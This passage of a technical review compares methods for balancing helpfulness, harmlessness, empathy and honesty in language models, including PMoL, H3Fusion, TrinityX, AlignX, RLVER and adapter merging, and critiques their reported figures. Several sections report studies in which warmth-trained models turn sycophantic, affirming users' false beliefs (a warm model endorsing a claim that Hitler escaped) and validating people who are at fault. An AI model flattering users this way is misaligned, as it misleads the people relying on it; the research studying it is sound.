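On this reading, switching from soft to hard is the same as raising β from 0.1 to 0.125. In the experiments, the switch lowered the average score from 1.714 to 1.486, while raising β tenfold, to 1, lowered it to 1.317. It would be odd for a 25% increase in β to lower the score more than half as much as a tenfold increase, so the code may differ from the printed formula. One standard version of the divergence, for weights that don't sum to 1, adds the total weight on the experts and subtracts the total target. It is lowest when the weights match the target exactly, with the other 0.2 on the empty expert.

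The printed loss also pushes down the empty expert's weight. Liu and colleagues leave this expert out of the loss calculation, but all seven weights come from the same softmax, so moving weight into the empathy group also takes weight from the empty expert. This may be one reason its average weight stayed below 0.1 for all three kinds of prompt. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the adapters' output is about a thousand times smaller than the frozen layer's, which leaves little for the empty expert to suppress. Removing the empty expert lowered the average score only from 1.714 to 1.698, and harmlessness rose slightly.

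### The training data and the unnamed model

Each objective has 10,000 preference pairs. The helpfulness and harmlessness pairs come from HH-RLHF. For empathy, Liu and colleagues combined two collections of emotional support conversations, ExTES and ESConv. These contain only one reply to each message, so the researchers used that reply as the chosen response and had gemma-2b, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, write the rejected one.

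This makes the chosen and rejected replies in the empathy data unusually easy to tell apart. All the rejected replies come from gemma-2b, a small model, so training could succeed by steering away from its style, even if the replies became no more empathetic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this clear gap and think it explains why empathy loses little when they mix the objectives. If many rules can separate the chosen replies from the rejected ones, training can settle on one that doesn't conflict with the other objectives. In HH-RLHF, models wrote both replies and people chose between them, so the differences are smaller.

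Some of the empathetic replies are also poor. In one example from the data, a person writes that they have just killed someone and are afraid of the police. The reply promises to be there for them and says the breakup seems to have affected them deeply. Liu and colleagues label this reply harmful, but also empathetic and even helpful. This is an early sign that making replies more empathetic can make them less accurate.

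The PMoL paper never names the model it trained. Gemma-2b only generated the rejected replies, and Qwen-7b and Gemma-2-2b appear only in the comparison of word choices. We therefore don't know how large the trained model was or whether it had already learned to follow instructions. Earlier instruction training could matter a great deal, because the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7b responded very differently to DPO in the earlier mixing experiments.

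### Scores on three objectives

Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model to score each objective. GPT-4o also scored the responses, and people scored those that GPT-4o refused to judge because of harmful content.

One baseline in the PMoL paper is JANUS, which trains a model with a different system prompt for each objective. The model must be given the applicable objective when it responds, so the paper reports tests with and without that information. The single LoRA adapter is applied only to the down-projection matrix of the feed-forward network in each layer.

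| Method | Helpfulness, reward model | Harmlessness, reward model | Empathy, reward model | Helpfulness, GPT-4o | Harmlessness, GPT-4o | Empathy, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.875 | 0.982 | 1.572 | 2.561 | 1.983 | 3.589 |
| LoRA | 1.474 | 0.615 | 2.762 | 2.854 | 1.867 | 4.542 |
| PMoL | 1.447 | 0.962 | 2.735 | 2.956 | 2.004 | 4.538 |
| JANUS, objective given | 1.462 | 0.858 | 2.642 | 2.872 | 1.842 | 4.079 |
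| JANUS, objective not given | 1.426 | 0.720 | 2.354 | 2.503 | 1.661 | 3.863 |
| LoRA, trained on each objective alone | 1.597 | 1.238 | 2.857 | 3.204 | 2.628 | 4.757 |
| PMoL, trained on each objective alone | 1.539 | 1.372 | 2.903 | 3.198 | 2.804 | 4.625 |

PMoL's average reward is 1.714, compared with 1.617 for LoRA and 1.143 for full fine-tuning. (Liu and colleagues print 1.637 and 1.137 for the last two, which don't match their own scores.) GPT-4o's scores put the three methods in the same order, averaging 3.166, 3.087 and 2.711.

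None of these three methods beats another on all three reward scores. LoRA leads PMoL slightly on helpfulness and empathy, by 0.027 each, and PMoL leads on harmlessness by 0.347. Full fine-tuning leads PMoL by 0.020 on harmlessness but is far behind on the other two, a surprisingly weak result that may be due to its training settings. PMoL compares better in the GPT-4o evaluation, where it beats full fine-tuning on all three objectives and trails LoRA only on empathy, by 0.004.

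PMoL still scores lower when trained on all three objectives together than when trained on each one alone. The average drop is 0.224, compared with 0.280 for LoRA. With GPT-4o as the judge, the drops are 0.376 and 0.442. On harmlessness, PMoL drops by 0.410 and LoRA by 0.623, which is about half of LoRA's score when trained on that objective alone. On empathy, PMoL drops more than LoRA, by 0.168 compared with 0.095. Separate groups of experts therefore reduced the conflict over harmlessness but did not remove it.

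The case for PMoL is slightly clearer with only two objectives. When both methods were trained on helpfulness and harmlessness, PMoL scored higher than LoRA on helpfulness (1.507 against 1.492) and on harmlessness (0.978 against 0.684). Adding empathy lowered the average of those two scores by 0.038 for PMoL, 0.044 for LoRA and 0.055 for full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that PMoL handles additional objectives better, but the 0.006 difference between PMoL and LoRA is too small to support that without repeated runs.

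### Several experts or a better loss?

PMoL differs from the single adapter in two ways: it has several experts with a router, and it has the grouping loss. Liu and colleagues also trained versions that separate the two:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Empathy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | 1.474 | 0.615 | 2.762 | 1.617 |
| PMoL without the grouping loss (β = 0) | 1.481 | 0.638 | 2.843 | 1.654 |
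| PMoL, β = 0.001 | 1.472 | 0.703 | 2.807 | 1.660 |
| PMoL, β = 0.1 | 1.447 | 0.962 | 2.735 | 1.714 |
| PMoL, β = 1 | 0.983 | 0.991 | 1.976 | 1.317 |
| PMoL, hard grouping loss | 1.129 | 0.946 | 2.384 | 1.486 |
| PMoL, equal weight for all experts | 1.453 | 0.691 | 2.757 | 1.634 |
| PMoL, Switch Transformer loss | 1.391 | 0.716 | 2.553 | 1.553 |

Using several experts and a router without the grouping loss raises harmlessness by only 0.023 over the single adapter. Adding the grouping loss raises it by another 0.324. This larger gain clearly depends on tying experts to objectives, because harmlessness stays around 0.7 in the last two rows, where the losses spread the work between experts without assigning them to objectives.

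It isn't clear, though, that the grouping loss reduces the conflict rather than shifting the balance. As β increases, harmlessness rises at every step while helpfulness and empathy fall. At β = 1, PMoL resembles full fine-tuning, with good harmlessness and poor helpfulness and empathy, although PMoL scores higher on all three. A developer could also shift a single adapter towards harmlessness by adding harmlessness pairs or giving them more weight in the loss. The most important comparison missing from the experiments is with such an adapter. Liu and colleagues didn't train one, so we don't know whether it would match PMoL's helpfulness and empathy at the same level of harmlessness.

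The soft constraint coefficients give the developer some control over the balance between objectives. When Liu and colleagues raised the coefficient for one objective from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowered the others to 0.75, the favoured objective's score rose by 0.079 for helpfulness, 0.035 for harmlessness and 0.112 for empathy. The other two scores fell by 0.056 to 0.091. However, changing the coefficients requires retraining.

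These changes in score are surprisingly large, since the printed formula implies a change of only 6% to 13% in the strength of the grouping loss. Empathy gained 0.112, more than the 0.072 it lost when β rose a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1. Again the code may differ from the formula, or scores may vary by about 0.1 between runs. Liu and colleagues don't report that variation. If it is about 0.1, PMoL's lead of 0.347 over LoRA on harmlessness is still well outside it, but the effect of the empty expert could be noise.

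Liu and colleagues measured the router's weights on test prompts for each objective and found only partial specialisation. The weights were much the same for all three objectives in the lower layers and differed clearly only in the higher layers. Perhaps the lower layers do not yet represent enough of the prompt's meaning for the router to tell the objectives apart.

The PMoL experiments also varied the rank and number of experts. Experts with a rank below 8 did worse, especially on helpfulness and harmlessness, while higher ranks brought no significant improvement. PMoL behaved much like a single adapter when it had too few experts. With 128 experts, many received weights below 0.001 and the scores dropped.

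The result doesn't depend on DPO. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with ORPO, a related algorithm that needs no reference model, and obtained scores of 1.401, 0.954 and 2.683. The average loss from mixing was 0.243, close to the 0.224 with DPO.

### Whether the averages can be trusted

The average combines scores from three reward models that may not share a scale. A gain of 0.1 on harmlessness may therefore represent a larger or smaller improvement than a gain of 0.1 on empathy, where scores are generally higher and training pairs are easier to tell apart.

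Even a large mismatch in scale would leave PMoL ahead of LoRA. LoRA leads by only 0.027 on each of helpfulness and empathy, so PMoL has the higher weighted average whenever harmlessness receives more than about 7% of the total weight.

The choice of average matters more in a second experiment, where Liu and colleagues trained on helpfulness and five kinds of harmlessness from BeaverTails as six separate objectives. They scored each kind of harmlessness with its own reward model and overall harmlessness with another. They also trained a version of PMoL that treats the five kinds as a single objective.

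| Objective | PMoL | PMoL, harms grouped together | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.971 | 0.983 | 1.136 | 0.722 |
| Discrimination and injustice | 0.291 | −0.116 | 0.052 | 0.410 |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 1.077 | 1.203 | 1.352 | 0.958 |
| Privacy violation | 1.505 | 1.562 | 0.807 | 1.883 |
| Violence and incitement | 1.449 | 1.667 | 1.058 | 1.347 |
| Abuse | 0.750 | 0.519 | 0.344 | 0.982 |
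| Harmlessness as a whole | 0.932 | 0.885 | 0.615 | 1.108 |

Liu and colleagues report that PMoL has the highest average, at 0.952, followed by 0.934 for the version with grouped harms, 0.915 for full fine-tuning and 0.876 for LoRA. But their average includes only helpfulness and overall harmlessness. If the six objectives are averaged equally, full fine-tuning ranks first with 1.050, compared with 1.007 for PMoL. PMoL also doesn't have the best score in any row of the results table. It avoids the worst results, which may be what a developer wants, but the experiment doesn't show that it handles six objectives better than full fine-tuning.

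Splitting harmlessness into five objectives also had mixed results, improving the scores for discrimination and abuse but lowering those for hate speech, privacy and violence.

### Computing costs

Running PMoL's several adapters one after another is slow, so Liu and colleagues run them in parallel. In training, this cuts the time for one PMoL module from 3.31 to 0.25 milliseconds. They say it makes training about four times as fast overall and text generation about three times as fast, bringing both close to LoRA's speed.

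The module is still slower than the frozen layer next to it, which takes 0.06 milliseconds in training. The grouping loss takes 17 milliseconds, but the training code rarely computes it. Liu and colleagues measure overall resource use as GPU memory multiplied by time, but they plot the values without stating them, so it is hard to judge exactly how much less PMoL uses than full fine-tuning.

A model with a single LoRA adapter can run at its original speed in deployment, because the adapter's correction always uses the same matrix, BA, which a developer can add to the frozen weights once. PMoL's experts and router must stay separate from those weights because its mixture changes with every token.

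### H3Fusion: the same problem with larger experts

In the same month, *H3Fusion* (Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a mixture for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. It started with three copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, each trained on example answers for one objective. The examples were 20,000 instructions with helpful answers, 27,186 safe answers from BeaverTails and 1,425 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

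Tekin and colleagues train the whole feed-forward network in every layer instead of using LoRA, and freeze the rest of the model. They then put the three trained networks side by side as experts. The resulting model has 15.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the original. A router selects two of the three experts for each token. Finally, they train the router and experts together on the mixed data.

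They found that the router also needed an extra loss. Their "gating loss" penalises the router for giving too little weight to the expert that matches the training example's objective. For one layer, the loss is −log w, where w is that expert's weight. This is identical to PMoL's hard grouping loss with one expert per group.

Tekin and colleagues measure helpfulness by how often GPT-4o prefers a response to one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. They measure harmlessness by the share of responses that a classifier flags as unsafe, so lower is better. The honesty score combines truthfulness and informativeness. Their average adds helpfulness and honesty, subtracts the unsafe share and divides by three. The averages below follow that formula, and the printed averages for the first four rows are up to 0.6 lower.

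| Version | Helpfulness (%) | Unsafe (%) | Honesty (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on the mixed data | 72.0 | 31.6 | 42.8 | 27.7 |
| Mixture without the gating loss | 72.0 | 30.4 | 39.9 | 27.2 |
| Mixture with the gating loss | 70.0 | 27.6 | 43.3 | 28.6 |
| Mixture with the gating loss and a penalty on expert weights | 74.0 | 29.0 | 42.1 | 29.0 |
| Best-tuned mixture | 80.0 | 28.8 | 41.7 | 31.0 |

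Without the gating loss, the mixture did slightly worse than one ordinary model trained on the same data, despite being more than twice as large. Adding the gating loss put the mixture ahead. It raised honesty by 3.4 points and reduced the unsafe share by 2.8, but lowered helpfulness by two points. This matches PMoL, where the router helped little without a loss to guide the choice of experts.

The penalty in the last two rows limits how large an expert's weights become. Applying it only to the safety expert raised helpfulness by four points and the unsafe share by 1.4 points, so it is another way to set the balance during training. The best-tuned mixture also benefited from a search over settings. Tekin and colleagues don't describe such a search for the single model, so part of the mixture's lead may come from the search. In the published version, Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) add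 a comparison with methods that merge models and report an advantage of 6.18%.

Even with the gating loss, the router did not always activate the expert with the matching label. Helpfulness and safety prompts mostly activated their own experts, but honesty prompts activated the helpfulness and safety experts together. Honesty examples make up only about 3% of the three training sets, so the router may have had too few to learn from. The honesty expert was also weak in other respects, scoring 6.8% on helpfulness. Yet the best mixture scored 41.7% on honesty, slightly above the 41.1% of the honesty expert alone, so routing that doesn't match the labels can still produce good answers.

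### TrinityX and AlignX: calibrating the router

A router is miscalibrated if its weights don't reflect how well each expert suits the prompt, for instance if it gives the helpfulness expert a weight of 0.9 when someone asks how to hurt a neighbour. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, argue that miscalibrated routing limits existing mixtures, including H3Fusion. Their system, TrinityX, is closer to PMoL because it trains three low-rank modules, one per objective, on a frozen model. It trains each module separately and then learns a router.

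To calibrate the router, TrinityX multiplies the router's weight for each expert by a second weight for that objective. It also penalises sudden changes in the weights from one step to the next. The formula adds the entropy of the weights, which is highest when all the experts have equal weight, to the loss. Since training minimises the loss, this term should concentrate the weight on one expert, although Kashyap and colleagues say that it encourages diversity among experts.

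The effect of calibrated routing depended on how the experts were trained. It raised the average from 38.1 to 48.4 with the separate low-rank modules, but lowered it from 46.8 to 44.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because the share of unsafe responses rose from 35% to 41%. With two further losses like those in H3Fusion, ordinary fine-tuning did better than the low-rank modules, by 50.5 to 48.8. These figures don't support the claim that the modules consistently help.

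TrinityX also warrants caution for more basic reasons. Kashyap and colleagues describe experts inside a language model whose internal state has 4,096 numbers, but their settings list experts that take 500 word-frequency features as input. They report using about 1.7 gigabytes of memory and 32-bit precision, but at that precision the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model alone take up about 28 gigabytes, so it is unclear what system produced the scores. Their best honesty score, 98.7%, is also far above the 41.7% that H3Fusion achieved with the same base model and benchmark.

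Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) followed their TrinityX with AlignX, presented in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*. They use the term "axis collapse" for when training on one objective erases what the model learned for another while the router also sends prompts to the wrong expert.

AlignX fine-tunes a full model for each objective, with a system prompt that stresses that objective, so its training is not parameter-efficient. It then compresses the change in weights and the model's typical internal activity into 256 numbers. A router distributes each prompt over three feed-forward experts, and two calibrators adjust the mixture. The "fractal" calibrator measures how complex the pattern of activity is, and the "natural" calibrator groups the activity for individual tokens into clusters and checks how coherent the clusters are.

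The calibrators add little. In Kashyap and colleagues' tests, the mixture averaged 47.5 without them. With both calibrators, the printed average is 48.6, although the individual scores average 49.5. The much larger gains in the abstract don't measure the calibrators' effect. Kashyap and colleagues claim a 171.5% higher win rate, but the baseline is 13.79%, the score of LLaMA-2 before any alignment. Their results table labels that row H3Fusion. The complete H3Fusion system scored 80%, so AlignX's 91.15% is an improvement of about 14%.

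These are the best results of the three systems on the same base model, with averages calculated by the same formula:

| System | What it trains | Helpfulness (%) | Unsafe (%) | Honesty (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3Fusion | Three sets of feed-forward networks and a router | 80.0 | 28.8 | 41.7 | 31.0 |
| TrinityX | Three low-rank modules and a router | 96.8 | 30.0 | 98.7 | 55.1 |
| AlignX | Three full models, then experts, router and calibrators | 91.2 | 29.4 | 91.1 | 51.0 |

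AlignX does worse than TrinityX on everything except safety, where the difference is less than a point. H3Fusion, the oldest of the three, gives the fewest unsafe responses. Even if the scores are reliable, calibration improved helpfulness and honesty but not harmlessness, where PMoL made its main gain. All three systems are also trained on example answers instead of preference pairs, and none of the experiments includes PMoL, so whether a calibrated router would improve PMoL remains untested.

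## What training for empathy costs in accuracy

PMoL's reward models score replies for helpfulness, harmlessness and empathy, but not for truth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) measures how much accuracy a model can lose when it learns to sound caring. The study first appeared in 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, and *Nature* published the later version in April 2026.

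### Training five models to sound warmer

The researchers took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to be warmer. They instructed GPT-4o to use empathy, reassurance and the informal tone of a trusted friend, and to keep every factual detail. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies with supervised fine-tuning.

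Four of the five models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small) each received a LoRA adapter of rank 8. The fifth, GPT-4o, had full fine-tuning through OpenAI's interface. All five lost accuracy, so the loss isn't limited to models trained with adapters. Using a small adapter doesn't prevent it either, since accuracy fell with rank 8 and two passes through a small dataset.

### More errors, especially for sad users

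Each model answered open-ended questions from four tests: general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and other disinformation (part of the MASK benchmark), and medicine (MedQA). The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge.

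The researchers then added a sentence or two to the same questions, in which the user expressed a feeling, deferred to the model or stated a wrong answer as their own belief. A model that affirms a user's belief whether or not it is correct is sycophantic. The extra errors of the warm models, compared with the originals, were as follows:

| What the user added | Extra errors (percentage points) |
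|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical models, and in one of them the gap on plain questions is 6.8 points instead of 7.4. The study's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of the four test averages. That range probably refers to particular models under the harder conditions.

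In one exchange from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and adds that they think he did. The original model answers that Hitler killed himself in Berlin. The warm model replies that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support this.

### What the controls rule out

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

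For these three models, neither the choice of conversations nor fine-tuning in itself explains the errors. The control doesn't isolate warmth completely, because cold replies are also more direct, which may help accuracy. The cold version of GPT-4o was also trained at a lower learning rate than the warm one, which would reduce any general damage from fine-tuning.

Reply length explains little of the increase in errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models' scores barely changed on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a developer who tracked only these measures would have seen little sign of a problem.

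However, warmth training may sometimes weaken refusals. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) report that it made models easier to manipulate into harmful output. They reduced the problem by rewriting the users in the training data as disagreeable and pairing them with warm, de-escalating replies. The models stayed warm, which suggests that some of the vulnerability came from training data that always paired warmth with agreement.

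### Is warmth to blame, or the data?

The cold control leaves out a simpler comparison, which is to train on the same conversations without changing their tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran it on a larger ShareGPT dataset of 15,870 conversations. These are the changes from each model's score before training, in percentage points:

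| Model and training replies | TruthfulQA | MASK | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original tone | −9 | −16 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm | −9 | −8 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B, original tone | −9 | +32 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B, warm | −6 | +34 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original tone | −3 | −26 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, warm | −2 | −11 | −5 | −9 |

Warm replies did better than the original ones in seven of the twelve comparisons and worse in four. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the accuracy loss is a mismatch between ShareGPT's long conversations and the short questions in the tests. This is a serious objection for small models, because the cold control didn't include Llama-8b, the only model that also lost general knowledge after warmth training.

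The result is weaker evidence against the warmth study's other findings. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, where tone can do little to affect the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues also found little change on multiple-choice questions, and their largest effects came from open-ended replies to users who were sad or mistaken. On Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test, all three models sided with the user more than 93% of the time before any training, so the test could hardly detect an increase.

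A second experiment by the same team gives some support to the view that warmth matters. They built 4,803 training examples from tasks similar to those in the tests and had GPT-4o answer them in two ways. Every reply in one set was warm, while the tone in the other depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm when a user sought agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the general damage disappeared with both sets. But on MASK, which here measured whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, training on the all-warm set lowered the scores of all three models, from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%. With the varied tone, the same models scored 42%, 51% and 62%.

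The prompts were the same in both sets, so the difference must come from the replies. Tone may not be the only cause, since a firm reply to a mistaken user also differs in content from a soothing one. MASK has only 125 questions, so the smallest gap is uncertain.

Varying the tone can also reduce empathy. In the ShareGPT experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a third version with a tone suited to each topic. On replies to people seeking counselling, it scored slightly lower than the untrained model for Llama (3.36 against 3.47) and much lower for Qwen (3.16 against 3.95). Uniformly warm replies had raised the scores to 4.28 for Llama and 4.00 for Qwen.

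### RLVER: rewards from a simulated user's mood

Supervised training teaches a model to copy a tone into every reply. Reinforcement learning can instead reward replies that make a particular user feel better. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach produced a large gain in empathy with almost no loss in mathematics or code.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios in which a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden goal for the conversation. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes the user's next message. The reward for the whole conversation is the final emotion score divided by 100. The researchers used both PPO and GRPO, and had some versions of the model write out their reasoning before each reply. They tested the model on 100 other scenarios.

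| Version | Empathy | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

The training settings list no adapter or rank, so Wang and colleagues probably trained the whole model. The same kind of simulated user supplied both the reward and the empathy score, which may inflate the measured gain.

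RLVER is consistent with the warmth study. The warm models also kept their mathematical ability, and Wang and colleagues didn't test factual accuracy or agreement with false beliefs. Their scenarios give some reason to worry about such agreement. In 66 of the 500, the user feels blameless and wants the model to agree, and in another 57 the user wants sincere praise for something they did.

### A lower bar for agreeing with everyone

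Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested how such users affect the model. They trained the same Qwen model in RLVER's environment, but with GRPO and a rank-32 LoRA adapter, and varied only the share of users who privately want validation. They report that these users make up 24.6% of RLVER's own mix, which matches the two groups above combined.

The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model endorsed 34% of these at-fault posters, meaning it told them they were not in the wrong and named no fault on their part. After training with no validation-seeking users, it endorsed 34% to 36%. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of such users raised the rate by 3.1 points according to one judge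 model and 4.4 according to another.

So rewarding a user's mood made the model more sycophantic only because some users wanted agreement. The model could rarely tell from the opening message what a user wanted, so it became more sycophantic with everyone else too. Asking for honesty hardly helped. In the runs with at least RLVER's share of validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 12.7 points when they made no request and by 11.1 points when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong.

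The model had not become worse at telling who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues show this with signal-detection theory, which separates how well a judge distinguishes two groups from how readily it says yes. If H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses and F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, the two quantities are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ ( z(H) + z(F) ),

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a lower bar for endorsement. Before training, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. If c then falls to −0.43 and d′ stays the same, the model endorses 78% of the blameless posters but also 53% of those at fault. This is roughly the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found: as the share of validation-seekers grew, c fell and d′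 held steady or rose slightly.

When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the adapter endorsed at least 96% of the users who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. This protects people who want candour, but those who are in the wrong and want validation are rarely corrected.

Wang and colleagues' RLVER models show a smaller effect. The GRPO version endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty 3.1 to 5.6 points more often than its base model, depending on the judge. Zhang and colleagues could evaluate six released empathy-trained models, and five showed an increase under both judges. These comparisons can't establish the cause, because the models also differ from their bases in training data and method. Reddit votes are moral judgments, so the experiment measures candour more than factual accuracy.

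### Why accuracy needs its own objective

Suppose training raises a model's empathy score from 0.5 to 0.8, leaves harmlessness at 0.8, and lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.8. On empathy and harmlessness alone, the new model dominates the old one, and a hypervolume computed from those two scores would increase. Once accuracy counts as a third objective, neither model dominates, and the developer has to decide whether the gain in empathy is worth the loss of accuracy. A developer who measured only empathy and harmlessness would not know about this trade-off.

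The warm models refused harmful requests as often as they did before warmth training but gave more wrong medical answers, so harmlessness is a poor substitute for accuracy. Helpfulness ratings may catch some errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict. If raters do this, a reward model trained on their choices would learn the same bias. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together but did not test this, so it remains unknown how much empathy a model would have to give up.

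An accuracy reward would also need to use questions that expose the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell only about half as much on plain factual questions as it did when an emotional user stated a false belief. A common sycophancy benchmark also failed to detect the problem found on the Reddit posts. The Qwen models' scores on it stayed within about 4 points of the base model's, while their endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. Penalising agreement would not be enough, because a model that agreed less often but judged fault no better would start to blame people who had done nothing wrong. The reward has to cover both people who are at fault and people who are not, so that the model is rewarded for telling them apart.

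## Merging adapters trained on one objective each

A developer who trains a model on a fixed mixture of objectives and later wants it to be more accurate usually has to train it again. Merging avoids this by training one adapter per objective and then combining the adapters' weights in proportions that suit the desired balance. The developer can change the balance without further training, and the merged model runs as fast as one with a single adapter. However, it may perform worse on each objective than the adapter trained for that objective alone.

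### Rewarded soups

The method began with Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. They started from one instruction-trained model, fine-tuned a separate copy on each reward, and averaged the copies:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ.

θᵢ is all the weights of the model trained on objective i. The merging weights wᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. With two objectives, moving w₁ from 0 to 1 gives a continuous range of models from two training runs. The developer can set the merging weights equal to the user's preference weights, or try several mixtures on validation prompts and keep the best.

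In their language experiments, Rame and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with PPO. One task was summarising news, with rewards for completeness and factual accuracy. They compared the merged models with models trained separately on weighted sums of the two rewards. Their version of hypervolume measures the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news, slightly worse than 0.340 for the separate runs, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, slightly better than 1.186.

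These results are only weak evidence about balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. In the conversational assistant experiments, the reward models all scored answers on whether they were adequate, and differed mainly in architecture and training. Merging models trained on such similar objectives is probably easier than merging a model that tends to comply and a model that tends to refuse.

Personalized soups, another method from 2023, uses the same approach to adapt a model to individual users. It trains one model for each preference and uses the user's preference weights directly as merging weights.

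### Two ways to average adapters

A LoRA adapter changes a layer by the product BA. If two models share the same frozen weights, averaging their full weights therefore means averaging the products:

wB₁A₁ + (1 − w)B₂A₂.

A developer could instead average the two B matrices, average the two A matrices, and multiply the results. This keeps the rank at r but gives a different answer. The first result minus the second is

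w(1 − w)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂),

which is zero if the adapters have the same A or the same B, but usually not otherwise.

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has two rank-1 adapters. The first copies the first input to the first output, and the second copies the second input to the second output. For the input (1, 0), the first adapter adds (1, 0) and the second adds nothing. With equal weights, averaging the products of each adapter's two matrices gives (0.5, 0). Averaging the matrices separately and then multiplying them gives (0.25, 0.25). This halves the intended effect and changes the second output, which neither adapter would have changed for this input.

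Averaging B and A separately can even cancel out two adapters that have the same effect on the model. Flipping the signs of both matrices leaves their product unchanged, but averaging the flipped matrices with the originals gives zero. The risk is smaller if the adapters start from the same random A and stay close to it during training.

Averaging the products avoids these problems, but the result can have a rank of up to 2r. The developer can add it to the frozen weights or store it as one larger adapter.

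The published descriptions don't make clear which version the implementations use. Rame and colleagues' formula averages complete weights, which implies averaging the products, but their main text doesn't explain how they handled the adapters. The pseudocode in *MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the adapters and then adds the result to the base model, which could describe either version.

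### Why averaging can work

A language model is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good models could produce a bad one. Rame and colleagues' method depends on linear mode connectivity, which requires the merged model to score at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the original models' scores. If one model scores 0.8 on helpfulness and the other 0.4, merging them in equal proportions must give a model that scores at least 0.6.

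A shared starting point makes this more likely. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, and over short distances a model's output changes almost linearly with its weights. Averaging the weights therefore has nearly the same effect as averaging the models' outputs.

The condition fails for networks trained separately from scratch. Two such networks may do similar work with their neurons in a different order, so averaging would combine weights with unrelated functions. Rame and colleagues note that attempts to realign the neurons have had only moderate success. They also cite failures in text classification. Long or aggressive fine-tuning could plausibly make the condition fail too, by moving the models too far apart.

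### TIES and DARE

Training on different objectives can move the same weight in opposite directions, even when the models start from the same point. Suppose helpfulness training raises a weight by 0.6 and harmlessness training lowers it by 0.2. Averaging the two changes raises the weight by 0.2, which is a third of the helpfulness change and in the opposite direction to the harmlessness change.

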